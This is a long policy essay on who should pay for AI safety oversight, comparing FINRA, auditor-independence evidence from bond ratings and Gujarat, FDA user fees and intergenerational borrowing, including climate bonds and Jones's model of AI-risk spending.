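The best-known plan comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August 2026 and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In July, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to set up a body to test the most capable models before release. He wrote that the body would need "substantial" funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class technical staff and buy enough compute for large-scale testing.

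Public institutes struggle both to recruit experts and to secure funding. A frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times the salary of the best-paid posts CAISI wants to fill. If industry provided the illustrative programme's $500 million a year, the body receiving it would have more than 18 times what NIST requested for CAISI.

The body would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores rather than by training compute. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

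Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees with Hassabis about who should hold the authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic has since drafted a bill along these lines, which would place independent evaluators under the Commerce Department. AI developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Industry funding is therefore compatible with government authority, and Hassabis's plan also included federal oversight.

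### How brokers pay for their regulator

Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. It oversees roughly 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, spends well over $1 billion a year and receives no tax money.

Each firm pays FINRA a yearly assessment based on its gross revenue and another based on the number of brokers it employs. FINRA also collects a tiny charge on most sales of shares, along with fees for registering brokers and reviewing documents. Its policy is not to rely on fines for its running costs, so inspectors' salaries do not depend on finding violations.

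Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that trades for the public to join FINRA, which can suspend members that don't pay their fees. FINRA's board sets its budget, but FINRA must file any fee change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees it, and the SEC can suspend the change. The SEC can also overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions.

FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on the board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this may not be enough, because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud. Government funding does not guarantee good supervision either, since the SEC investigated him several times and also missed the fraud.

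After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Most of the board's money comes from the companies those firms audit rather than from the firms themselves, and the SEC approves its budget each year. An AI oversight body could similarly fund its inspections of developers by charging the businesses that buy access to their models. Those businesses would have some reason to want good inspections.

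### From a federal plan to a private one

TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day. In June, the industry had seen the alternative, direct government control, when the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for two weeks. By 17 July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

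Support inside the government did not last. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been talking among themselves. In late September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a further report that the three would go ahead with a standards body without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

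The body does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and no budget or formula for sharing the cost has become public. The founders have not explained what it could do to a company that ignored it.

The private version would be funded by the industry, as FINRA is, but membership would be voluntary and no federal agency would supervise it. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said of such arrangements in TechCentral, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Suppose the three founders split a $500 million budget equally, paying about $167 million each. If one left after a critical report, the other two would have to pay $250 million each or cut the budget by a third.

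### The cartel objection

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but in a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, he objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

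A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict supply or keep others out. The founders of a standards body would help write its tests, and if the tests became compulsory, rivals would have to pass them to sell a frontier model in the United States. The tests might require staff and records that the founders already had but a smaller company would have to pay for. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development, in which competitors would agree to produce less for a time.

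American antitrust law normally forbids such agreements, so developers have asked for exemptions. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many developers sincerely hold their views about safety, but that cheaper open-weight models also threaten their business. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones, so a rule that delayed open-weight models by another four months would be worth a lot to the founders.

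Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with all three. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source representatives seats on the board. These measures address part of the complaint, but the exemption does little to help a company that wants to reach the frontier.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that companies that could benefit from weak oversight must not write the rules that bind them. A body that the founders controlled could write rules that are too soft on the founders, as ARI fears, and too hard on their rivals, as Gomez fears.

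The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes dividing the work by who may pay for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could fund testing equipment for all evaluators to share, through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons. Writing specifications probably costs far less than running the tests, so most of the money could still come from industry. However, the government or a donor would have to fund the specifications before any testing could begin.

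### Audits that developers buy

A legislature can also require developers to hire and pay auditors themselves. Illinois did this in Senate Bill 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large developers' compliance, starting in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*. The state doesn't need its own laboratory, and the payments never pass through its budget.

Congress could still change this. An early version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on large training runs, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on third-party audits. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, announced that state laws more protective than the bill would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would probably allow Illinois's audits if they were stricter than the federal ones.

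Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company's board will aim to have an independent committee review compliance by the end of January. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, although Trump called it "morally binding".

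If six developers each paid $2 million for a yearly audit, the total would be $12 million, or 2.4% of the illustrative programme's annual budget. The audits would only check whether developers followed the rules, so work on new methods of detecting deception would go unfunded.

An auditor that kept one of these clients for five years would earn $10 million from it, and might lose most of that by writing a harsh first report. Credit rating agencies came to face a similar incentive when they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated instead of the investors who read their ratings. Moody's switched first, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

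Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies issuing the bonds, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too. This did not require bribery, because the companies wanted high ratings and could take their business elsewhere.

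### Gifts and who controls them

Gifts have so far funded research more than enforcement. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The four companies contributed, as did donors including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, first administered the grants. After the institute closed in 2025, the Forum took over the fund, so an association of developers now manages money for independent research on their products.

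The whole fund would pay for about a week of the illustrative programme. In February 2026, OpenAI gave a similar amount, $7.5 million, to the Alignment Project, a research fund created and led by Britain's AISI, a government institute. A researcher with an awkward finding would have less to fear from OpenAI under that arrangement than if the company had chosen the project.

Anthropic's latest pledge is much larger. Shortly before its stock market listing, the company promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. VandeHei and Allen (2026) calculate in *Behind the Curtain* that this stake would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Earlier pledges by founders and employees bring the total promised for the public good to about 20% of Anthropic's shares.

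A payout of 0.5% a year from a $100 billion fund would cover the illustrative programme, but Anthropic has promised the money for public benefit in general. VandeHei and Allen contrast the pledge with Sam Altman's idea of giving shares to the government and Elon Musk's idea of giving them directly to the public. They write that in Anthropic's version, the company controls the wealth.

OpenAI has a similar problem of control. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which then owned about a quarter of the company, promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

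Even independent trustees would have a conflict of interest while the fund held mostly Anthropic shares. Suppose an evaluator the fund supported found a serious flaw in Anthropic's newest model, and the shares fell by 20%. A $100 billion fund would lose $20 billion, or 40 times the evaluator's annual budget. As with shares held by a government, selling early would reduce the conflict, but the trustees might have to wait until post-listing restrictions on sales expired.

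### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying for inspections comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the existing rules. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

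Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them also audited other factories under the old rules in the same period, and there they continued to report as before. Because the same auditors reported differently under different terms of employment, it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest audit firms.

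The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so their result does not show how much the central pool achieved by itself. An auditor whom the factory could not dismiss might still have guessed at readings if nobody had checked them. The pool would also have had the same effect if factories had funded it through a compulsory charge, as long as none could choose its auditor or withhold the fee.

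Illinois could copy this by collecting the audit fees from developers and assigning auditors at random. But only a handful of firms may be able to audit a frontier developer, and some will already sell it other services. Repeat checks would also be harder, because AI evaluation has no instrument comparable to a chimney gauge. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that developers now grant access release by release, under non-disclosure agreements. If a randomly assigned auditor needed the developer's permission to see the model, the developer would still have some power over the result.

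### Drug companies and review deadlines

American drug companies have helped pay for the approval of their own products since 1992. A company that applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with clinical data in fiscal 2026 paid about $4.7 million, and makers of approved drugs also pay annual fees. These fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

In return for the fees, the companies wanted faster decisions, and the FDA agreed to targets. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six, with an extra two months for filing in many cases. It used the fees to hire more reviewers. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (US Government Accountability Office, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months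 in 2001.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the last two months before a review deadline. The odds that a manufacturer later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times. The odds of receiving the most serious type of warning label were 4.4 times as high.

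Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA economists and scientists replied that the dataset contained errors and the agency's own records showed no statistically significant link. In 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues analyzed more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications may also tend to take until the deadline, which would explain part of the pattern.

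Other researchers think the faster reviews were worth the risk. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the loss from unsafe drugs was 56,000 years. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of drugs withdrawn rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1986–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000.

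None of these findings shows that a reviewer approved a drug to please the company that had paid. The FDA receives the fees whatever it decides, and a company seeking US approval can't apply to a more lenient agency. Industry did influence the terms of the FDA's work, and it renegotiates the targets with the agency every five years, before Congress renews the fees. For the first ten years, the law prevented the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which companies had less reason to want than quick decisions.

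Something similar could happen to an AI standards body. Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days, and developers will want it to stay that short even if models become harder to test. They may also pay more willingly for tests that let them release a product than for investigations of what went wrong after release. If the body's budget came with a deadline for reviews, the body would need the right to extend a review when a test produced an alarming result.

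### When politicians hold the money

An overseer that depends on appropriations has to keep legislators happy, and they sometimes punish work they dislike. In 1996 Congress cut $2.6 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun injury research the year before. It also barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. Congress did not approve new money specifically for gun research until the 2020 budget.

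The cut was a tiny part of the agency's budget, but researchers took it as a warning. An AI institute that angered a powerful senator or a large developer could be treated the same way. Congress can also close an office by withdrawing its funding, as it did in 1995 to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators on science and technology for more than twenty years.

Presidents can put pressure on an agency without Congress. Fees did not protect the FDA in April 2025, when the Department of Health and Human Services began to dismiss about 3,500 of the agency's staff. The department said it would spare drug reviewers, but the reviewers depended on some of the people who left. A compulsory charge on developers would give an AI institute an income, but the president's appointees would still control hiring if the institute were part of a government department. Reserves and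 multi-year budgets can delay the effect of a cut, though they can't stop a minister from replacing the director.

Industry funding can make an overseer more independent of politicians but less independent of developers. How much independence it loses depends on who holds certain powers over it, and developers need not hold those powers just because they pay.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the budget or price | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop the money |
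|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | FINRA's board; the SEC can suspend fee changes | FINRA | No single firm, unless it leaves the business |
| Planned Standards Authority | Founding developers | Not public | Not public | Probably any founder, unless a contract binds it |
| Ordinary private audit | The audited company | The company and the auditor | The company | The company, when the contract ends |
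| Gujarat's experimental audits | A central pool | The researchers | A random draw | No single factory |
| Drug-review fees | Drug companies | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | The FDA | Congress, when the law expires every five years |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Congress | The Commerce Department | Congress, every year |

In an ordinary audit, the company has every power in the table, and the evidence from Gujarat and the bond market suggests that this makes the results worse. Drug companies pay very large sums but cannot choose their reviewer or withhold the fee over a decision they dislike. Their influence comes from negotiating the budget and deadlines together, as an industry.

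The founders of the Standards Authority could give up some of these powers without waiting for a law. They could sign a contract to fund it three years in advance, let an outside panel appoint the evaluators, and promise access to every frontier model before release. At $500 million a year, each of the three founders would pay $500 million upfront, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the summer of 2026. The contract would keep the body running after a critical report, but only until it came up for renewal.

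## Which generation should pay

A levy would collect the illustrative programme's $500 million a year from developers while the work goes on. Borrowing would leave the bill to whoever pays taxes from the eleventh year. Many people think it is wrong to leave bills to their grandchildren, though some economists think public borrowing cannot shift the cost to later generations.

### Whether debt moves a cost forward

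The economist Abba Lerner argued in the 1940s that a nation does not become poorer by owing money to its own citizens. An evaluator who tests AI models in 2027 can't write banking software in the same hours, so the country goes without that software whether it pays her with a levy or a bond. When the government repays the bond in 2047, it taxes some people living then to pay others. Essential Scholars (2023) compares this to a wife handing money to her husband, which makes the household neither richer nor poorer.

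James Buchanan (1958), in *Concerning Future Generations*, replied that individual people, rather than nations, pay for public debt. The buyer of a bond makes no sacrifice, because he gives up money now in order to have more later. Taxpayers in the year of the borrowing pay nothing, while later taxpayers have to pay and get no bond in exchange. Buchanan tested this by asking who suffers if the government wastes the money. The bondholder still gets his interest, so only the later taxpayer is worse off. The later taxpayer also pays if the government spends the money well, though he may then gain more than he pays.

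The dispute continues. In *Government Debt and Future Generations*, Murphy puts Paul Krugman and Dean Baker on Lerner's side and Buchanan's followers on the other, who point out that generations overlap, so a cost can pass from one to the next. Suppose Ann, who is 65, buys a $100 bond in 2027 at 4.5% interest. In 2037 she sells it to Ben for $155 and spends the money. In 2047 the government taxes Cara, who was ten when it borrowed, to pay Ben $241. The nation owed the money to itself throughout, but Ann and Ben earned a normal return and Cara paid for the project.

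Buchanan was asking who pays, whereas Lerner was counting the nation's output. Even for output, Lerner's claim holds only if citizens own the bonds and the borrowing doesn't reduce investment. Foreign investors hold about 30% of the US federal debt held by the public, and repaying them sends money abroad. If savers buy government bonds instead of financing factories, later workers inherit fewer factories and produce less.

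Buchanan also used "future generation" to mean anyone living in a later period, including the same person a year older. That sense fits the illustrative programme, because taxpayers would repay its debt between the eleventh and thirtieth years. If everyone aged 20 to 65 paid an equal share, people born after the programme began would pay only about 6% of the total. Many of the other taxpayers would be middle-aged by then. Most of the cost would fall on people born later only if the government kept replacing the old bonds with new ones.

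### Families that save for the tax

Buchanan allowed one exception, which he took from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. A government that needs money for a war can tax a man £2,000 now, or borrow the sum and tax him £100 a year to cover 5% interest. If he foresees the yearly tax, he will consider himself £2,000 poorer either way. Buchanan thought this held only for people with property. Someone who owns nothing can't leave his children a debt, so he has no reason to worry about taxes due after his death.

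Robert Barro argued in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974) that government borrowing need not shift costs from one generation to the next. In his model, parents care how well off their children will be and decide how much to leave them. If the government cuts the parents' taxes by $100 and plans to tax the children to repay the loan, the parents can save the $100 and leave it to the children with interest. The children can then use the inheritance to pay the tax.

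For families to offset future taxes completely, parents have to expect the tax, be able to save at the government's interest rate, and already plan to leave something to their children. A parent who would prefer to leave a debt will spend the tax cut, and so may a person without children. The taxes also must not change how much people work or save. Johnson, Parker and Souleles (2006) found that American households spent 20% to 40% of their 2001 tax rebates on food and other non-durable goods within about three months. Families that offset future taxes completely would have saved the money.

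The illustrative programme would cost each American about $1.50 a year, and people are unlikely to change what they leave their heirs over so small an amount. Buchanan's account therefore fits this case better, and borrowing would move the cost to later taxpayers.

### Benefit, risk and means

Whether later taxpayers should bear some of the cost depends on which principle of fairness one applies. Richard Musgrave, one of the founders of modern public finance, argued that people should pay for public projects as they use them. This "pay-as-you-use" principle underlies golden rules for borrowing, and it lets later taxpayers share the cost of lasting research but not of routine evaluations.

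The principle that those who benefit should pay doesn't set a clear repayment period for money borrowed to prevent a disaster. Everyone alive afterwards benefits, as do their descendants, and the benefit doesn't wear out as a building does. One could defend repaying the debt over twenty years or two hundred.

A second principle is that those who cause a risk should pay to reduce it. For AI, that means developers, their investors and perhaps the customers whose spending funds more powerful models, rather than later taxpayers, who did not train them. The same question arises in climate policy, where *Public debt and intergenerational ethics* (Rendall, 2021) offers the people who caused the problem the excuse that societies had organised themselves around fossil fuels before they discovered global warming. Frontier developers can hardly use that excuse, since several of their chief executives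 have warned of catastrophic risks while building the systems.

The choice could also depend on who can best afford to pay. If incomes grow by 2% a year after inflation, the average person will be 49% richer in twenty years. Rendall asks why, if the rich should pay a larger share within a generation, the same shouldn't hold across generations. But some of the people best able to pay are alive now and own AI companies.

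### Who a levy reaches

People in the same generation bear different shares of the burden, though arguments about debt often treat each generation as a single payer. A levy on developers falls on their shareholders and customers, some of whom live abroad, in proportions that depend on how much of the levy developers can add to their prices. It takes almost nothing from a nurse who owns no shares and never pays for a chatbot. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own.

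Any cost that shareholders bear falls mainly on current shareholders. Suppose a government announces a ten-year levy of $500 million a year that developers can't pass on. Investors who discount future income at 8% a year would value those payments at about $3.4 billion, and the companies' combined share value would immediately fall by that amount. Someone who bought shares five years later would pay a price that already allowed for the levy. Ricardo's reasoning works better here than it does for income tax, because people trade shares at prices that reflect expected costs.

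A levy can still leave later generations worse off. If developers paid it by building fewer data centres, those generations would inherit less equipment. The effect would be slight, because a levy of this size is tiny compared with the industry's capital spending.

| Way of paying | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Mostly today's AI shareholders and customers | Years 1–10 |
| General taxes | Today's taxpayers | Years 1–10 |
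| Borrowing, repaid from general taxes | Later taxpayers | Years 11–30 |
| Borrowing, repaid from a later tax on AI | Mostly AI shareholders and customers when the government announces the tax | Years 11–30 |

A levy therefore does well on two of the principles, since it charges the people closest to the risk, many of whom are rich. It does less well on benefit, because people who never use AI would also be safer. General taxes would be fairer in that respect.

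### A bank for the climate

The most detailed plans for making later generations pay to prevent a disaster come from climate policy. In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), the philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley proposed an international lender for this purpose. They argue that the world can control climate change without anyone making a sacrifice, now or later.

The argument starts with people who burn fuel. They ignore the harm to others, so they burn more than they would if they had to pay for that harm. This is wasteful because some change could usually make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. For example, the victims could pay the polluters to pollute less, and both sides would gain.

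The present generation could be compensated for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, even though people in 2100 can't send money back. Broome and Foley illustrate this with two islands. The wind carries smog from Windward Island to Leeward Island and is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back. However, the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can cut their smog, keep some of the gifts as compensation, and still leave the Leeward Islanders better off. Similarly, the present generation leaves its descendants roads and cities as well as greenhouse gas, and it could leave them fewer roads and a safer climate.

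In practice, governments would put a price on carbon, which would hurt consumers and the owners of coal, oil and gas. They would compensate both groups with the carbon revenue and by selling bonds. The bonds would raise interest rates and draw savings away from ordinary investment, so that people could consume as much as before. Broome and Foley agree with Lerner that future governments will repay the bonds to future people, and they deny that the debt burdens later generations as a whole. In their view, the real payment is the ordinary investment given up, such as roads that are never built.

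The bonds might run for 300 years, far beyond the fifty or so usually considered long-term in bond markets. Few governments could borrow for that long on reasonable terms, so Broome and Foley want a new bank backed by carbon taxes or a share of national revenues. To stop countries from leaving the bank, they suggest requiring members of the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund to belong to it.

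Pensions could move money in the same direction. A middle generation could pay more to the old while it is working and collect more from the young when it retires. *The Climate-Pension Deal* models a chain of such payments, in which each young generation compensates the old for earlier cuts in emissions.

Rendall thinks one country or a small group of countries could act without waiting for a world bank, by borrowing abroad to fund clean technology on the scale of the Apollo programme, which he puts at over $15 billion a year in today's money. That is thirty times the size of the illustrative programme. Governments could fund AI safety research the same way, because other countries could use the published results without having agreed to anything.

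### Numbers for a deal between generations

The economist Jeffrey Sachs objects to treating climate policy as a choice about how much weight the future deserves. In *Climate Change and Intergenerational Well-being*, Sachs (2014) calculates that at a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for only 5% of the same benefit today. Few people are comfortable with that, but there is no agreement on the right rate.

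His model avoids the question by letting the government move money between two generations. The first works in period one and retires in period two, when the second is working. Suppose cutting emissions lowers the first generation's wages by $2, and the government borrows $2 to cut that generation's taxes. In period two, the younger workers repay $3, including interest, but avoid $10 of climate damage to their wages. The first generation has lost nothing and the second is $7 better off. The deal works if the avoided damage exceeds the repayment, so nobody has to decide how much a future person's welfare counts.

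Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues tested the idea in a much larger simulation in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021). Simulated people live for up to 55 periods, so many age groups are alive at once, and energy comes from coal, oil, gas and clean sources. They looked for the tax and transfers that would raise every generation's welfare by the same percentage, and by as much as possible. With high climate damage, the best carbon tax started at $70 a ton and rose by 1.5% a year, and every generation's welfare rose by almost 5%.

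The gain depends heavily on how much damage is assumed. In their 2019 working paper, which assumed damage one-sixth as large, the starting tax was $30 and the gain was only 0.73%. Later generations paid up to 8.1% of lifetime consumption, while early ones received up to 1.2%. Without these transfers, people alive at the start lost up to 0.84%.

*Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, by Kotlikoff and three of the same colleagues, divided the world into regions. Equal gains for everyone required some future generations to pay exceptionally large amounts. If no generation in any region paid more than 10% of its consumption, everyone could still gain at least 4%. But the carbon tax did far too little unless all the major emitters, especially China, adopted it immediately.

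Those are large transfers for a government to promise on behalf of people who don't yet exist. Repayments for the illustrative AI programme would be only about 0.0015% of national income a year, so it is much less difficult politically. But nobody has a damage function for AI comparable to those climate economists use, and even those produced estimates of gains that differed more than sixfold.

### Asking victims to pay

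Broome and Foley accept that their plan leaves an injustice in place. If you harm someone every day and she pays you to stop, you are both better off, but you have still wronged her. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls such proposals "intergenerational extortion". Maltais (2015), in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, grants that this objection has force, since the present generation is the one putting future people in danger, and it can set the terms only because it dominates people who can't answer back.

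Broome and Foley's defence is practical. They think a sacrifice by the present generation would be better, but decades of climate negotiations have failed to obtain one. Replying to them in *A World Climate Bank*, Arrhenius calls paying off the fossil fuel industry morally repugnant but concedes that it might be necessary.

Rendall rejects the comparison with extortion because nobody is bargaining or making threats. In his view, whether a particular debt takes too much from future generations depends on how much the present generation owes them in total. People could always save more for their descendants, and few call it unjust that they don't.

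The objection applies differently to AI safety. Broome and Foley would pay emitters, whereas the illustrative programme would pay evaluators and researchers, so later taxpayers would be funding protection rather than paying those who create the danger. Developers would still gain, because borrowing would spare them the cost of reducing a danger they helped to create.

The practical defence of borrowing is also weaker for AI than for climate policy. Climate policy requires changes in how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes, while New York has already enacted a charge on a handful of AI companies. A government that could pass a levy of less than 0.4% of two developers' revenue can't claim that borrowing is its only option. Where a legislature refuses any levy, Broome and Foley's argument is strong again, because a debt is better for later generations than no safety work.

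Maltais doubts that borrowing would persuade people even in the climate case. He argues that supporters of borrowing underestimate the cost of compensating everyone now alive so that nobody makes a sacrifice. If the borrowing reduced investment in schools or medical research, for instance, living people would feel the loss.

### What safety is worth to people alive now

In *Is there anything like green bonds for x-risk mitigation?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer asks whether Broome and Foley's method could pay for other long-term projects. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the danger of human extinction or a permanent collapse.) The writer thinks it fair for future generations to repay climate bonds because they benefit most.

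Maltais cites an estimate that it takes a century for 60% to 90% of the warming from a carbon dioxide emission to appear, so many people who pay to cut emissions die before most of the benefit arrives. An AI disaster, by contrast, might come within ten or twenty years and kill people who could have paid to help prevent it. People alive today may therefore have enough reason to pay for AI safety without passing some of the cost to future generations.

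Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much they should be willing to spend. The model in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has a typical person divide income between consumption and safety before a one-time danger:

maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

subject to c + x = y

Here y is income, c is consumption and x is spending on safety. The function u turns consumption into well-being, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β reduces that value slightly because it comes later. The person has no way to borrow and places no value on anyone born in the future. Spending reduces the danger as follows:

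δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

In his baseline, Jones assumes that the chance of extinction without safety spending (δ₀) is 1% over a decade and that spending can remove at most half of that risk (the fraction φ). The parameter α measures how quickly money removes it, and he assumes that spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies usually do when they write safety rules.

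Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Across ten million simulations he ran with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), or 620 times the cost of the illustrative programme.

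All those results give no weight to future people. When Jones also counts one future generation the same size as the present one, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with his own value of life. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.5% risk of death is worth $50,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $5,000 a year, or 5.9% of GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. Society should not pay more than this even to remove all of the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP would cost about $134,000 a person over the decade and remove two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth $33,000.

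The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model seems to measure spending against ten years of income, but the value of life against one year. With matching units, the first dollar of spending would return about 41 cents at the baseline, where the risk is 1%, so the best amount to spend would be zero. If the risk were 5%, the first dollar would return about $2. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, but the questions weren't limited to the next decade.

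Jones's method gives a simple test for a smaller programme, although setting a budget from his figures would be unwise. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $5 billion programme is therefore worth its cost to them if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 1.5 in a million. This calculation leaves out people in other countries, later generations and disasters short of extinction.

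On Jones's curve, spending $5 billion would lower a 1% risk by about 0.6 in a million, too little to justify the cost, but would lower a 5% risk by about three in a million, which is enough. The curve assumes that the first billion dollars reduces the risk barely more than the hundredth billion does. If funders choose the best projects first, the first few billion should reduce it by more than the curve implies. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, so the case rests on judgement, though a very small reduction would be enough.

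If the programme passes a cost-benefit test that counts only people alive now, they gain more than they pay as a group, even if general taxes fund it. They therefore need no compensation from later generations, which is the main reason for climate bonds. An 85-year-old might still lose slightly, since she has fewer years of life to protect. Later generations would also benefit, which is still a reason for them to contribute under Musgrave's principle that those who benefit from public spending should help pay for it.

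### Debts that only survivors repay

Another argument for borrowing is that a tax takes money from people whatever happens next, whereas a debt has to be repaid only if AI doesn't kill everyone. In that case, AI may have made people so much richer that they can easily afford the bill. Rendall makes a similar argument about climate change when he expects later generations to be wealthier "provided we avoid ecological catastrophe".

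The table applies the argument to the $472 million a year that would repay the illustrative programme's debt. It ignores inflation and population growth.

| What happens | Share of national income that repayment takes, compared with no growth |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | No repayment |
| AI triples national income | 67% smaller |
| Income grows by 2% a year for twenty years | 33% smaller |
| A disaster that people survive shrinks income by 30% | 43% larger |

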